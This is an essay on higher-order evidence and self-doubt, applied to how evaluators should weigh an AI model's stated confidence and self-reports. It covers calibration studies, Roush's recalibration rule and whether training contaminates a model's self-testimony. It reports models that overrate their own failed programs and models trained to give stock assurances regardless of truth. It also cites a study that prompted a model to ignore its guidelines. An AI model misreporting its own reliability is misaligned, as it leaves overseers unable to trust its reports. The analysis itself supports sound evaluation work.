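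Suppose that the hand is at 53 and she thinks 52, 53 and 54 equally likely. She should be certain that it is somewhere from 52 to 54. If it were at 52, her evidence would make 51, 52 and 53 equally likely, so she should be only two thirds confident that it is from 52 to 54. The same would be true at 54. Her estimate of how confident she should be is therefore the average of 1, 2/3 and 2/3, or about 78 per cent. Being certain of a claim while estimating that she should be less than certain of it is akratic, but it is hard to find any mistake in her reasoning.

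Elga and Horowitz both accept that akrasia can be rational in cases like this one. Evidence that a belief is irrational is usually a sign that the belief may be false. The viewer can see that this connection fails here, because the claim is true at all three positions, including the two where she should be less sure of it. The connection does hold for Aisha, because she may well be short of fuel if her calculation was faulty. The clock case therefore does not justify her staying 99 per cent confident.

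Elga's amended principle allows for the clock example. It asks people to defer to the rational levels of confidence only after those levels are updated on the information that they are rational. Skipper explains why the original principle cannot accommodate any doubt about what is rational. Under that principle, someone who supposes that a certain set of confidence levels is the rational one must, on that supposition, adopt the whole set. On the same supposition, they are certain that the set is rational, so they cannot also adopt a set that includes doubt about this.

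Philosophers therefore have to give up either Rational Reflection or the assumption that such doubt can be rational. Skipper prefers to give up the assumption. Dorst (2018) gives up the principle in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, using his own confidence in the paper's thesis as an example. He has good arguments for the thesis, but he has often been overconfident in his past theses. In his model he should be 70 per cent confident in the thesis, 75 per cent sure that this is the right figure and 25 per cent sure that the right figure is 60. The average is 67.5 per cent, so he is slightly more confident than he expects he should be. Greco tries to avoid the choice by arguing that evidence can be available for one task and not for another, so that "what my evidence supports" means different things in the two halves of the akratic thought.

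These disputes concern small mismatches or unusual set-ups. If Aisha keeps her confidence at 99 per cent when half the conclusions people reach at her altitude are wrong, the mismatch is large, and her case lacks the clock's special feature.

### The view from the ground

Higher-order evidence can matter to one person and not to another who has all the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Aisha's risk of hypoxia gives someone on the ground with the same charts and readings no reason to doubt that she has enough fuel. In Christensen's example, a friend who didn't drink the drugged coffee can solve the puzzle about Ferdinand and be sure of the answer, even knowing about the drug, provided the friend has no reason for self-distrust.

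An evaluator is usually on the ground too, but may have much less evidence than the pilot. We have to infer how far Christensen's point applies in that case. Suppose a dispatcher in Honolulu knows that 80 per cent of planes on this route have enough fuel, and that healthy pilots are right about their fuel 99 per cent of the time.

Aisha's hypoxia matters a great deal if the dispatcher has only her radio message that she has enough fuel. The same message from a healthy pilot would raise the dispatcher's confidence from 0.80 to above 0.99. But a pilot at Aisha's altitude would be equally likely to send it whether or not she had enough fuel, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the dispatcher's confidence should stay at 0.80. Elga distinguishes an adviser's information from her judgement. A drunk weather forecaster may have excellent data and draw foolish conclusions from it. Aisha's readings are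 also excellent, but the dispatcher receives only her judgement of them.

Jurors are often in this position, since they may have only a witness's word for what happened. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) examine how far philosophers' accounts of higher-order evidence apply to successful cross-examination. If a lawyer shows that the only witness was barely awake, the jurors can't stay as confident as before by pointing to the witness's good view of the street.

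But if Aisha also radios her readings and the dispatcher does the calculation at sea level, the dispatcher should be 99 per cent confident. The same would be true if Aisha had drawn no conclusion. This assumes that she read the dials correctly. If there is a 20 per cent chance that she garbled the figures so badly that they are useless, the dispatcher should be about 95 per cent confident.

Reading Aisha's working and finding it plausible is a weaker check. If this check passes every correct calculation and half of the faulty ones, the dispatcher's confidence should rise only from 0.80 to 0.89. A check by a co-pilot breathing the same thin air would be even weaker.

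The dispatcher may instead have a separate gauge that transmits directly from the tank and is right 95 per cent of the time. If it shows enough fuel, confidence should rise from 0.80 to about 0.99 without any help from Aisha. One match between the gauge and her message is only weak evidence that she is healthy, because a hypoxic pilot would also be right half the time.

"The answer is right but the source is unreliable" is therefore a sound verdict for a dispatcher who has redone the calculation or read the gauge. It is also sound for a dispatcher with only the radio message if "right" means 80 per cent likely, because that confidence comes from the record of other planes. If that dispatcher stays more than 99 per cent confident after learning about Aisha's altitude, the verdict is akratic. Akrasia concerns one's own beliefs, so doubting another person's reasoning is not akratic in itself.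 But the dispatcher's extra confidence rests only on Aisha's reasoning, so doubting her reasoning means doubting that the confidence is justified.

An evaluator can apply the same test to a model by asking how confident they would be if they had never seen the model's conclusion. An evaluator who has rerun the model's code can reasonably accept the result while still considering the model unreliable, but one who only found its explanation persuasive has to ask how often a faulty explanation would have persuaded them.

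### "I feel fine"

If Aisha adds that she feels fine, the dispatcher learns almost nothing, because hypoxia leaves people feeling fine. Suppose that 98 per cent of healthy pilots and 95 per cent of hypoxic ones would say this, and that the dispatcher initially thinks she is equally likely to be healthy or hypoxic. Her statement raises the probability that she is healthy from 0.50 to 0.51. If the remaining pilots would all say they feel strange, hearing that from Aisha instead would lower the probability to 0.29.

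The Independence principle allows anyone to consider how Aisha feels. Christensen counts feeling clear-headed among the facts that people may use to judge their own reliability. But hypoxia doesn't change that feeling, so "I feel fine" is weaker evidence about hypoxia than about a condition that people usually notice, such as seasickness.

The dispatcher would learn more by giving Aisha a sum with a known answer. If healthy pilots get it right 95 per cent of the time and hypoxic ones half the time, a right answer raises the probability that she is healthy to 0.66 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.09. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model reasoned carefully has the same choice, and should prefer a problem with a known answer if the model can't detect any sign of its own errors.

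### When a model doubts its own reasoning

Suppose a model states that two drugs are safe to take together and adds that its reasoning is probably faulty. Those who would have Aisha hold firm would say that the model should not have made the claim if its information doesn't support it, and that if its information does support the claim, the model should not have accepted that its reasoning was probably faulty. A level-splitter would say that both statements could be rational. Those who favour revising would say that the model should have lowered its confidence in the claim, so its flat assertion that the drugs are safe is too strong.

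These verdicts are about the model, and an evaluator who has only its two statements does not have to settle them. For the evaluator, the admission is ordinary evidence about someone else's reasoning. Suppose the model is right about 90 per cent of such drug combinations overall, but only 60 per cent when it adds this admission. The evaluator should then be 60 per cent confident that the drugs are safe, and all three views allow this. Tal could not call the admission superfluous here, because the evaluator has no other evidence that settles what to believe. An evaluator who looks up the combination in a good reference work can rely on that instead, regardless of the model's admission.

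The three views give an evaluator different advice only when the doubt extends to the evaluator's own reasoning. Suppose the evaluator reads the model's argument, finds it convincing and goes from 60 to 95 per cent confident. The model then warns that such arguments persuade readers whether or not they are sound, and the evaluator knows from earlier tests that this is true of readers like them. The evaluator is now in Aisha's position. If the argument is sound, someone who holds firm would stay at 95 per cent and dismiss the warning. A level-splitter would also stay at 95 per cent, but would add that the argument probably doesn't support that confidence. Someone who revises would set aside how convincing the argument seems and return to 60 per cent.

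If patients will take the drugs, the evaluator should go back to 60 per cent. Tal could call this prudent, and Lasonen-Aarnio would say that an evaluator who ignored the warning could be criticised, though neither thinks rationality requires the change.

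## Correcting a model's stated confidence by its record

An evaluator can correct a model's stated confidence by checking how often the model has been right at that level. If 70 per cent of the answers it gave with 90 per cent confidence were right, the evaluator can read its next "90 per cent" as 70. A figure that is too high can still be useful after this correction, provided the model states lower figures when it is more likely to be wrong.

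### Calibration and discrimination

A model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of stated confidence, the share of right answers equals that level. It discriminates well if it tends to state higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on models' confidence before and after reasoning, points out that a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

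Suppose four models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 | 70 | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50, 50% on 50 | 45 and 25 | 0 points | 0.74 |
| C | 99% on 50, 90% on 50 | 45 and 25 | 24.5 points | 0.74 |
| D | 95% on all 100 | 70 | 25 points | 0.50 |

To get the calibration error, we group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The discrimination score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

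Model A has no calibration error, but its stated confidence doesn't indicate which 30 answers are wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same kind of model to show that calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination. Model C is overconfident throughout, but the answers it gives with 99 per cent confidence are right far more often than those it gives with 90 per cent.

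Another common measure, the Brier score, penalises both faults. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model B scores 0.17, A scores 0.21, C scores 0.25 and D scores 0.27.

### Roush's rule

The philosopher Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives a rule for correcting confidence by reliability. Let q be a claim, M(q) the confidence a model states in it, and PR the objective probability, which an evaluator can estimate from the model's record. If P is the evaluator's own confidence, the rule is:

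P(q given that M(q) = x and PR(q given M(q) = x) = y) = y

If the model states confidence x, and claims like this one are true with probability y when it does so, the evaluator should have confidence y. The evaluator uses x only to find the relevant part of the record. Roush states the rule mainly for people correcting their own beliefs, but she thinks they should apply it to other speakers too. In her example, Alice is 90 per cent sure of something, and the hearer believes that when Alice is that sure she is right only half the time. A hearer with no other relevant information should be 50 per cent confident.

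Roush derives the rule from David Lewis's Principal Principle, by which people should match their confidence in a claim to what they take its objective probability to be. When Alice states 90 per cent confidence, the objective probability of her claim is 50 per cent. The hearer should therefore take the claim's objective probability to be 50 per cent and be 50 per cent confident in it.

Suppose an evaluator has checked 200 answers in which a model stated 90 per cent confidence, and 140 were right. With no other evidence about the next such answer, the evaluator should be 70 per cent confident in it. The model's true accuracy on such answers is probably between 63 and 76 per cent. If the evaluator had checked only 20 answers and found 14 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent.

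The correction can also raise the stated confidence. If a model has been right 80 per cent of the time when it stated 60 per cent confidence, the evaluator should read its "60" as 80.

Kelly objects that the Independence principle treats good and bad reasoners alike, and the same objection applies to simple rules of this kind. Roush's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, describes an alternative from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Suppose Anton reasons correctly, Ana draws the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, and people in their condition are right 60 per cent of the time. Sliwa and Horowitz think both should be 60 per cent confident in Anton's conclusion. Roush replies that Ana can't follow this advice, because she can't tell which conclusion the evidence supports. An evaluator who has only a model's answer can't tell either, and has to rely on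 the model's record.

### When the record itself is uncertain

Evaluators are often unsure whether a record still applies. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extends the rule to such cases by taking an average. Suppose r is the probability that the speaker's confidence x is accurate, and m is the probability the claim would have if it isn't. Then:

confidence in q = r × x + (1 − r) × m

If the speaker could be wrong by any amount in either direction, Roush sets m at 0.5, the average of all the possibilities. In her example, a pilot at risk of hypoxia starts 99 per cent sure that she has enough fuel, then decides that this confidence is equally likely to be accurate or off. The pilot's new confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 74.5 per cent. If she had started at 70 per cent, she would drop only to 60 per cent.

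An evaluator can average in the same way after a developer updates a model. Suppose the model was right 70 per cent of the time when it said "90 per cent" before the update, and the evaluator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that this is still true. If the evaluator has no idea how often the model would be right otherwise, their confidence in its answer should be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 0.66. The 0.50 is the weakest part of this calculation. If the question has four options and the evaluator thinks an unreliable model would guess at random, 0.25 is a better figure, and the result is 0.61.

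### Why a constant figure cannot help

The corrected figure is informative only if it differs from how often the model is right overall. If a model is right on half of all questions but on 70 per cent of those where it states 90 per cent confidence, that statement should raise the evaluator's confidence from 50 to 70 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 2.33. If the model is right on 70 per cent of all questions, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement gives the evaluator no reason to change their confidence.

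A model that always states the same confidence must be in the second position, because its record at that figure is its whole record. In the table above, correcting model C by its record turns it into model B, which is calibrated and still discriminates, while correcting model D only turns it into model A.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a model very like D. He had six models answer 41 questions about finance and insurance documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or above for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and was right 83 per cent of the time. An evaluator who already knew its accuracy would learn almost nothing more from its stated confidence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was right on 95 per cent of the 97 answers it rated at 90 or above, but on only 65 per cent of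 the 20 it rated between 80 and 89. An evaluator who did not know its record might have trusted the two groups of answers about equally.

Even GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was informative the few times it fell. After Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, the model gave five answers a confidence below 90, and four of them were wrong. The exact rates are uncertain because the study used few questions and its automatic grader rejected some correct answers with unexpected wording.

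### Stated confidence in answers

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required precise arithmetic or reasoning about physical objects. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

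Guessing among the four options and stating 25 per cent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Its calibration error was 34 points, compared with 7 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on all four types of question, so Roush's rule would raise its stated confidence.

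The best models also did well on a more practical task. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, had 19 language models label texts for features such as emotion, political ideology and politeness. The best-calibrated model had a median calibration error of 6.6 points across tasks. An evaluator could use confidence figures that accurate with little correction, at least for similar labelling.

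### Forecasts of success at tasks

Models are often much less accurate when they forecast whether they can complete a hard task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave a probability of success for each and then spent up to three weeks on them. The researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would solve about 54, but it solved 9.

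| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

These forecasts are very poor as probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.351, but they distinguish solved from unsolved problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 per cent chance, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the first group, while expecting most attempts to fail. Roush's rule corrects a forecast in the eighties to about 38 per cent, but that estimate is based on only eight problems, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 69 per cent.

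The design may make the model look more overconfident than it generally is. Because the model picked the problems using its own forecasts, the list would tend to include those it had overestimated and leave out those it had underestimated.

Other studies have found overconfidence on problems that the model did not choose. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before starting. Their average forecast exceeded their success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found agents that predicted a 77 per cent success rate but succeeded 22 per cent of the time.

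In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested slightly older models on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The researchers then offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying a dollar for a working program and costing a dollar for a failed one. They chose tasks that the model had an even chance of being able to do. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit.

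All the models made roughly the choices that would have been right if their stated probabilities had been accurate. This is some evidence that they reported their estimates candidly, since they acted on the same estimates, but the estimates were too high.

Doing the work does not always make a model better at judging its success. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for new estimates after every step of longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Telling the agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates, so the wording of a request can matter more than how much the agent has seen.

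Models that grade their own finished programs can be badly wrong in either direction. *AgentTime* (2026) compared the scores models predicted for their programs with the actual scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 percentage points on average and gave high marks even to failures. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes predicting a score in the mid-90s for a program that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

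### What post-training does to calibration

Most early findings on calibration, reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), concerned the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word, rather than the confidence it states. These probabilities are generally well calibrated after pretraining, but several studies from 2022 onwards found that post-training makes their calibration considerably worse. Zhu and colleagues (2023) attributed this mainly to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and to machine-written training data.

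Research from 2023 also found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The well-known claim that post-training ruins calibration therefore does not show that stated confidence is useless. It may still be too high, and one suggested reason is that models imitate how people express certainty.

Training can also improve calibration. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) added a stage that ranks a model's attempts by the probability the model gave each final answer, then rewards reasoning similar to that in the top-ranked attempts. Calibration improved on logic problems and multiple-choice questions.

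The effect also depends on the training method and on when the evaluator measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared three ways of training models on mathematics. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, gave the most useful confidence before the model began to reason. Training on worked examples gave the best signal for when to stop reasoning early, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, gave the best signal for combining several finished attempts. In distilled models, high confidence late in the reasoning could even be a sign of error. An evaluator should therefore build the record from confidence measured at the same stage as the confidence they want to correct.

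Developers can also correct the figures without retraining the model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several methods for this. One is histogram binning, which in effect applies Roush's rule automatically by sorting past answers into bands of confidence and replacing each band's figure with the share of those answers that were right.

### When the record does not apply

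A record is a good guide only to questions like the ones that produced it. Suppose that when a model states 90 per cent confidence, it is right 95 per cent of the time in history and 45 per cent of the time in law, and the evaluator has 200 such answers, half from each subject. The pooled record gives 70 per cent, which is far too low for history and far too high for law. Roush advises using the most specific class of cases that has data and that there is reason to think relevant. But a narrower class contains fewer past answers, so evaluators have to accept some mismatch or a very uncertain rate.

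Jev is a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of labels and returns a probability for each. Ibrahim and Zaki found that when its confidence was at least 90 per cent, it was right on about 82 per cent of items in the median task. But when it judged empathy in conversations between people supporting one another, it was right on only 38 per cent of the items where it was that confident, which is roughly chance. Someone who knew only the median would have trusted these labels far too much.

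The right correction depends on a task's difficulty as well as its subject. Every model in *Blind Spots* lowered its forecasts on the harder of two sets of tasks, but its success rate fell further, so its overconfidence grew by two or three points. A correction based on easy tasks will therefore tend to be too small for hard ones.

Applying the same adjustment to every prediction can make some of them less accurate. An evaluator who noticed that Opus 5 usually underrated its programs might add 10 points to each of its predictions. But in one *AgentTime* case, involving the source code of the PHP programming language, both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about 70 per cent for programs that scored 7 and 14.5, so adding 10 points would have increased Opus 5's error.

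A model's record also does not necessarily apply to its successor. In ConfidenceBench, calibration error fell from 14 points in Claude Opus 4.5 to 7 in Opus 4.6, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The same model may behave differently outside the test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that stated probabilities may partly reflect how the request is worded. Their test also required a figure for every answer, and the figures a model gives unprompted in ordinary conversation could have a different record.

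Finally, a good record does not make an absurd answer credible. Roush gives the example of a diner, normally good at arithmetic, who confidently says that each person's share of an ordinary restaurant bill is 500 dollars.

### How people judge confident witnesses

People with no record to consult tend to believe whoever sounds more certain. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, had 108 people read statements from two witnesses to a car accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was confident. Participants rated the confident witness more credible (4.38 compared with 3.79 on a six-point scale), and 63 per cent chose to believe his statement over the other witness's.

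Participants then learned that both witnesses had identified the wrong man. The confident witness's rating fell to 2.67, while the unsure witness's rose slightly to 4.10. Only 22 per cent of participants still preferred the confident witness's statement.

It makes sense to penalise a confident witness more for an error, because the error is stronger evidence that he is poorly calibrated. Suppose a hearer thinks a witness is equally likely to be well calibrated or to be right only half the time, whatever confidence he states. If the witness said he was 90 per cent sure and was wrong, the probability that he is well calibrated falls from 0.50 to 0.17. If he said 60 per cent, it falls only to 0.44.

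When participants learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver, the confident witness's rating recovered to 4.07, about the same as the other witness's. This largely replicates Tenney and colleagues (2008), though in their study the rating recovered completely. The twin explains the error without any fault in the witness's judgement, so it's reasonable to hold the error against him less.

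In a second experiment, with 109 people, both witnesses were right, and the confident one's rating rose to 4.79. Security footage then showed that neither could have seen the passenger's face. The confident witness's rating fell to 3.43, below the unsure witness's 3.94, although he had been right.

These participants judged both whether a witness was right and what his confidence was based on. Roush's rule leaves out the basis for confidence unless the record separates well-founded confidence from lucky guesses. An evaluator can often separate the two for an agent by keeping one record for answers where the log shows that the agent opened the relevant document and another for answers where it did not.

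## What training does to a model's testimony about itself

When a model says that it is honest, its developer has often trained it to say so. The contamination argument concludes from this that evaluators should give no weight to what models say about themselves. It has two premises:

1. Training selects what a model says about itself.
2. The selection does not depend on whether the statement is true.

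If both hold, the model would have learned to make the statement even if it were false, so the fact that the model makes it is no evidence that it is true. Titelbaum's jester is in a similar position, because he had to tell tales of seduction whether or not he was a seducer.

Training clearly shapes how models describe themselves. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts that it inevitably shapes the model's "personality, identity, and self-perception". The claim that training selects self-descriptions regardless of their truth is more doubtful, because it depends on what the graders, whether people or other models, can check when they choose between a model's answers.

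### Beliefs with a suspicious history

Philosophers debate a similar argument about people. A critic might tell an atheist that she believes there is no God only because atheists raised her. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts his discussion of such challenges with a belief that has a good cause. White thinks Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory helps cause this belief and is also his grounds for it.

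An atheist upbringing can lead someone to become an atheist without obviously giving them grounds for atheism. Philosophers disagree about what people should do when they notice that one of their own beliefs was caused in this way. White argues against the view that they should generally give the belief up. Katia Vavova thinks they should revise it if its history gives them good independent reason to think it is mistaken.

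An evaluator can apply White's distinction to a model that says it is good at organic chemistry. If the developer trained the model to say so after testing it on chemistry and finding that it did well, the cause of the statement includes grounds for believing it. The cause includes no such grounds if the developer trained the model to sound capable because customers like capable assistants.

Even a groundless statement is not evidence against what it claims. Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes someone who looks at a wall, becomes more confident that it is red, and then learns that her eyes are right only half the time in these conditions. She should return to her original confidence, whatever it was. Similarly, an evaluator who starts with a probability of 0.70 that a model is reliable, raises it because of the model's assurance, and then learns that the assurance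 was groundless should return to 0.70 rather than drop below it.

Schoenfield mainly argues that this simple treatment fails when people doubt their own judgement of what their evidence supports. An evaluator can still use it, because the evaluator is doubting the model's words rather than their own judgement.

### The credibility trap

In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2025) describes a "credibility trap," arguing that a developer cannot avoid contaminating a system's testimony by choosing a different kind of training. If the developer trains the system to deny that it is conscious, its denials may be mere compliance. If the developer trains it to express uncertainty, the uncertainty may be a performance. If the developer trains it to claim consciousness, the claims may only reflect what earned a reward.

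A model's statements about its own reliability may reflect how it was trained to describe itself rather than how reliable it is. This applies both to assurances from a model trained to be confident and to admissions of weakness from one trained to be modest. Leaving the subject out of post-training would not solve the problem, since the model would then draw on what people and other chatbots have written about themselves.

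But the trap shows only that training might explain a statement. To find out how much training explains in practice, researchers need to see the training material, which the developers of the leading models do not publish in full.

### Tracing a self-description through training

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) studied two families of small open models and set two conditions for a model's statements about its own consciousness to count as evidence. The reference condition is that the "I" in the statement must refer to the system that produces it. The causation condition is that the state being reported must help produce the report. She compares a model that fails the causation condition to a tape of someone saying that it is raining. The recording may be clear, but it provides no information about today's weather because that weather had no part in making it.

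Both conditions also apply to claims about reliability. A model's statement "I am good at organic chemistry" fails the reference condition if the model is repeating a claim about another model from its training text. It fails the causation condition if the model would say the same thing no matter how badly it did at chemistry.

Šekrst used models whose developers had published saved copies from many points in their training. The Pythia models learned from text collected before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2 learned from four trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of newer text that includes some transcripts. She tested 66 copies from pretraining, plus OLMo 2 after each of three stages of post-training. Her 40 test items were mostly about consciousness and feelings, and the models produced about 90,000 continuations.

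She also counted phrases in the training material. The table shows how often each phrase occurs per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text and in the two main sets of post-training material.

| Phrase | Pretraining text | Example dialogues | Ranked pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
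| "I don't have access" | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| "I don't have time" | 366 | 106 | 165 |

OLMo 2 picked up little of the standard chatbot denials from the web during pretraining, contrary to what Šekrst had expected. At the end of pretraining, only 1.8 per cent of its continuations described the writer as an AI in the first person. Across all of pretraining, about three quarters of such descriptions came in response to prompts for a story about a chatbot, so the model was mostly writing lines for a character. After training on the example dialogues, which contained only about 0.65 billion tokens, 31 per cent of its continuations described the writer as an AI in the first person.

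The next stage trained the model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. When asked ten questions about itself plainly, the model answered yes 12 per cent of the time, down from 25 per cent before this stage. Graders in this kind of training cannot see whether a model has feelings. If some of its denials were false, the process would not reveal this, and the model would go on making them just as often.

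The finished model's answers also depended heavily on how the request was worded. Asked simply "Are you conscious?", it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 replies. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. Asking for a one-word answer without hedging reduced the denials to 15 and produced nine claims of consciousness. On the ten questions, the model gave denials 59 per cent of the time when asked without any preamble and 92 per cent when the prompt first stated that the model had no inner life.

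Chat products insert hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Removing these markers had the largest effect Šekrst found, reducing the share of continuations that described the writer as an AI from 34 to 5 per cent. Much of the trained self-description therefore depended on the text assigning the model the role of assistant.

Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim of it. Someone who dismisses "I am conscious" as a product of training cannot then quote "I am not conscious" as the model's considered view.

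Her largest models had 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training changes). The assistants most people use have far more parameters and have had much more post-training. She also points out that tracing where a sentence came from does not rule out that an internal state contributes to it. She concludes that these models have not met the causation condition, which leaves open whether other models could.

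The table's row for "I don't have access" bears directly on reliability. The phrase is about seven times as common in the example dialogues as in the pretraining text, and 15 times as common in the ranked pairs. A model could learn it from dialogues in which the assistant had no search tool, then repeat it to a user whose product includes one, where it would be false.

### When training makes a statement better evidence

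Nobody knows how to check whether a model is conscious, so graders cannot reward true answers about consciousness more than false ones. But they can check statements about reliability, such as whether a model's chemistry answers were right or whether it ran a test, so training can select for the true ones. Šekrst accepts that preference training can be reliable about whatever graders can check.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability of 0.70 that a model is reliable at some kind of task. The model might have had no training in describing its reliability, training that rewarded assurances whether or not they were true, or training in which graders compared its assurances with its results.

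| Training | Assurance if reliable | Assurance if unreliable | Likelihood ratio | Probability after an assurance | Probability after no assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on this subject | 90% | 40% | 2.25 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| To reassure regardless | 99% | 98% | 1.01 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Graded against the facts | 90% | 10% | 9.00 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

The contamination argument holds for a model that learned to reassure regardless of the facts, since its assurances give an evaluator almost no new evidence. But if graders checked a model's assurances against the facts during training, that training made its assurances much stronger evidence than they were before. So "it was trained to say that" is an objection only once the evaluator knows what the training rewarded.

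The proportion of a model's statements about itself that are true is a poor guide to how it was trained. Suppose a model is reliable at 95 per cent of the kinds of task an evaluator gives it, and that for each kind it calls itself either reliable or unreliable. With the rates in the table, the model that learned to reassure regardless would describe itself correctly about 94 per cent of the time, compared with only 90 per cent for the model graded against the facts. The first model scores better because it nearly always calls itself reliable and usually is, but its assurances are useless for finding the tasks at which it fails.

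Training can also teach a model to give assurances regardless of their truth and still leave them some value as evidence. Suppose a model learns to give a stock assurance half the time and otherwise answers as it did before. It would then vouch for itself 95 per cent of the time if it was reliable and 70 per cent if it was not, and an assurance would raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.70 to 0.76. If it gave the stock assurance 90 per cent of the time, the probability would rise only to 0.71. The contamination argument's conclusion that a statement is no evidence at all therefore holds only if training has almost completely replaced the model's earlier way of answering.

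An evaluator may not know whether the developer trained a model to reassure or trained its self-reports to match the facts. If the two are equally likely, whether or not the model is reliable, an assurance raises the probability that it is reliable from 0.70 to 0.80. The assurance also raises, from 0.50 to 0.60, the probability that the developer trained the model to reassure, because such a model gives more assurances.

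A model can make a true statement about its reliability without monitoring itself. If a developer tests a model on chemistry and trains it to report the result, the model's "I am good at chemistry" works like a label that a manufacturer prints on a bottle after testing the contents. The label is good evidence if the test was good. But if another company then trains the model further on legal documents and its chemistry gets worse, the statement may stay the same, just as a bottle keeps its label when someone changes the contents. Evaluators should therefore give such statements less weight once anyone has modified the model. A model that could detect its own errors might revise the claim without being trained to.

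### Do people have the same problem?

Petruzella objects that people apply the contamination argument selectively. They accept a model's statements about history but dismiss its statements about its inner states as products of training. A model also learns history from human writing, so if that origin were enough to discredit its statements, people should dismiss those about the Battle of Hastings too.

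The best answer is that history books depend on what happened, and historical evidence reaches a model through scholars' books in its training text. Human descriptions of feelings contain no comparable evidence about what, if anything, a model feels. Petruzella considers a version of this answer the strongest objection to his own argument. He replies that people trust models about history because they can check the answers, rather than because they have traced where the answers came from. He adds that nobody demands an outside source of evidence before believing a person who reports being in pain.

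A developer can supply the missing evidence about reliability by testing the model, marking its answers and training it on the results. Without that step, books and websites written before the model existed could at most provide evidence about similar models. An evaluator can therefore have a principled reason to trust a model about the Battle of Hastings but doubt its account of its own skill at chemistry. Petruzella recognises that people already take some self-reports seriously. Calibration researchers, for example, treat a model's stated uncertainty as useful data.

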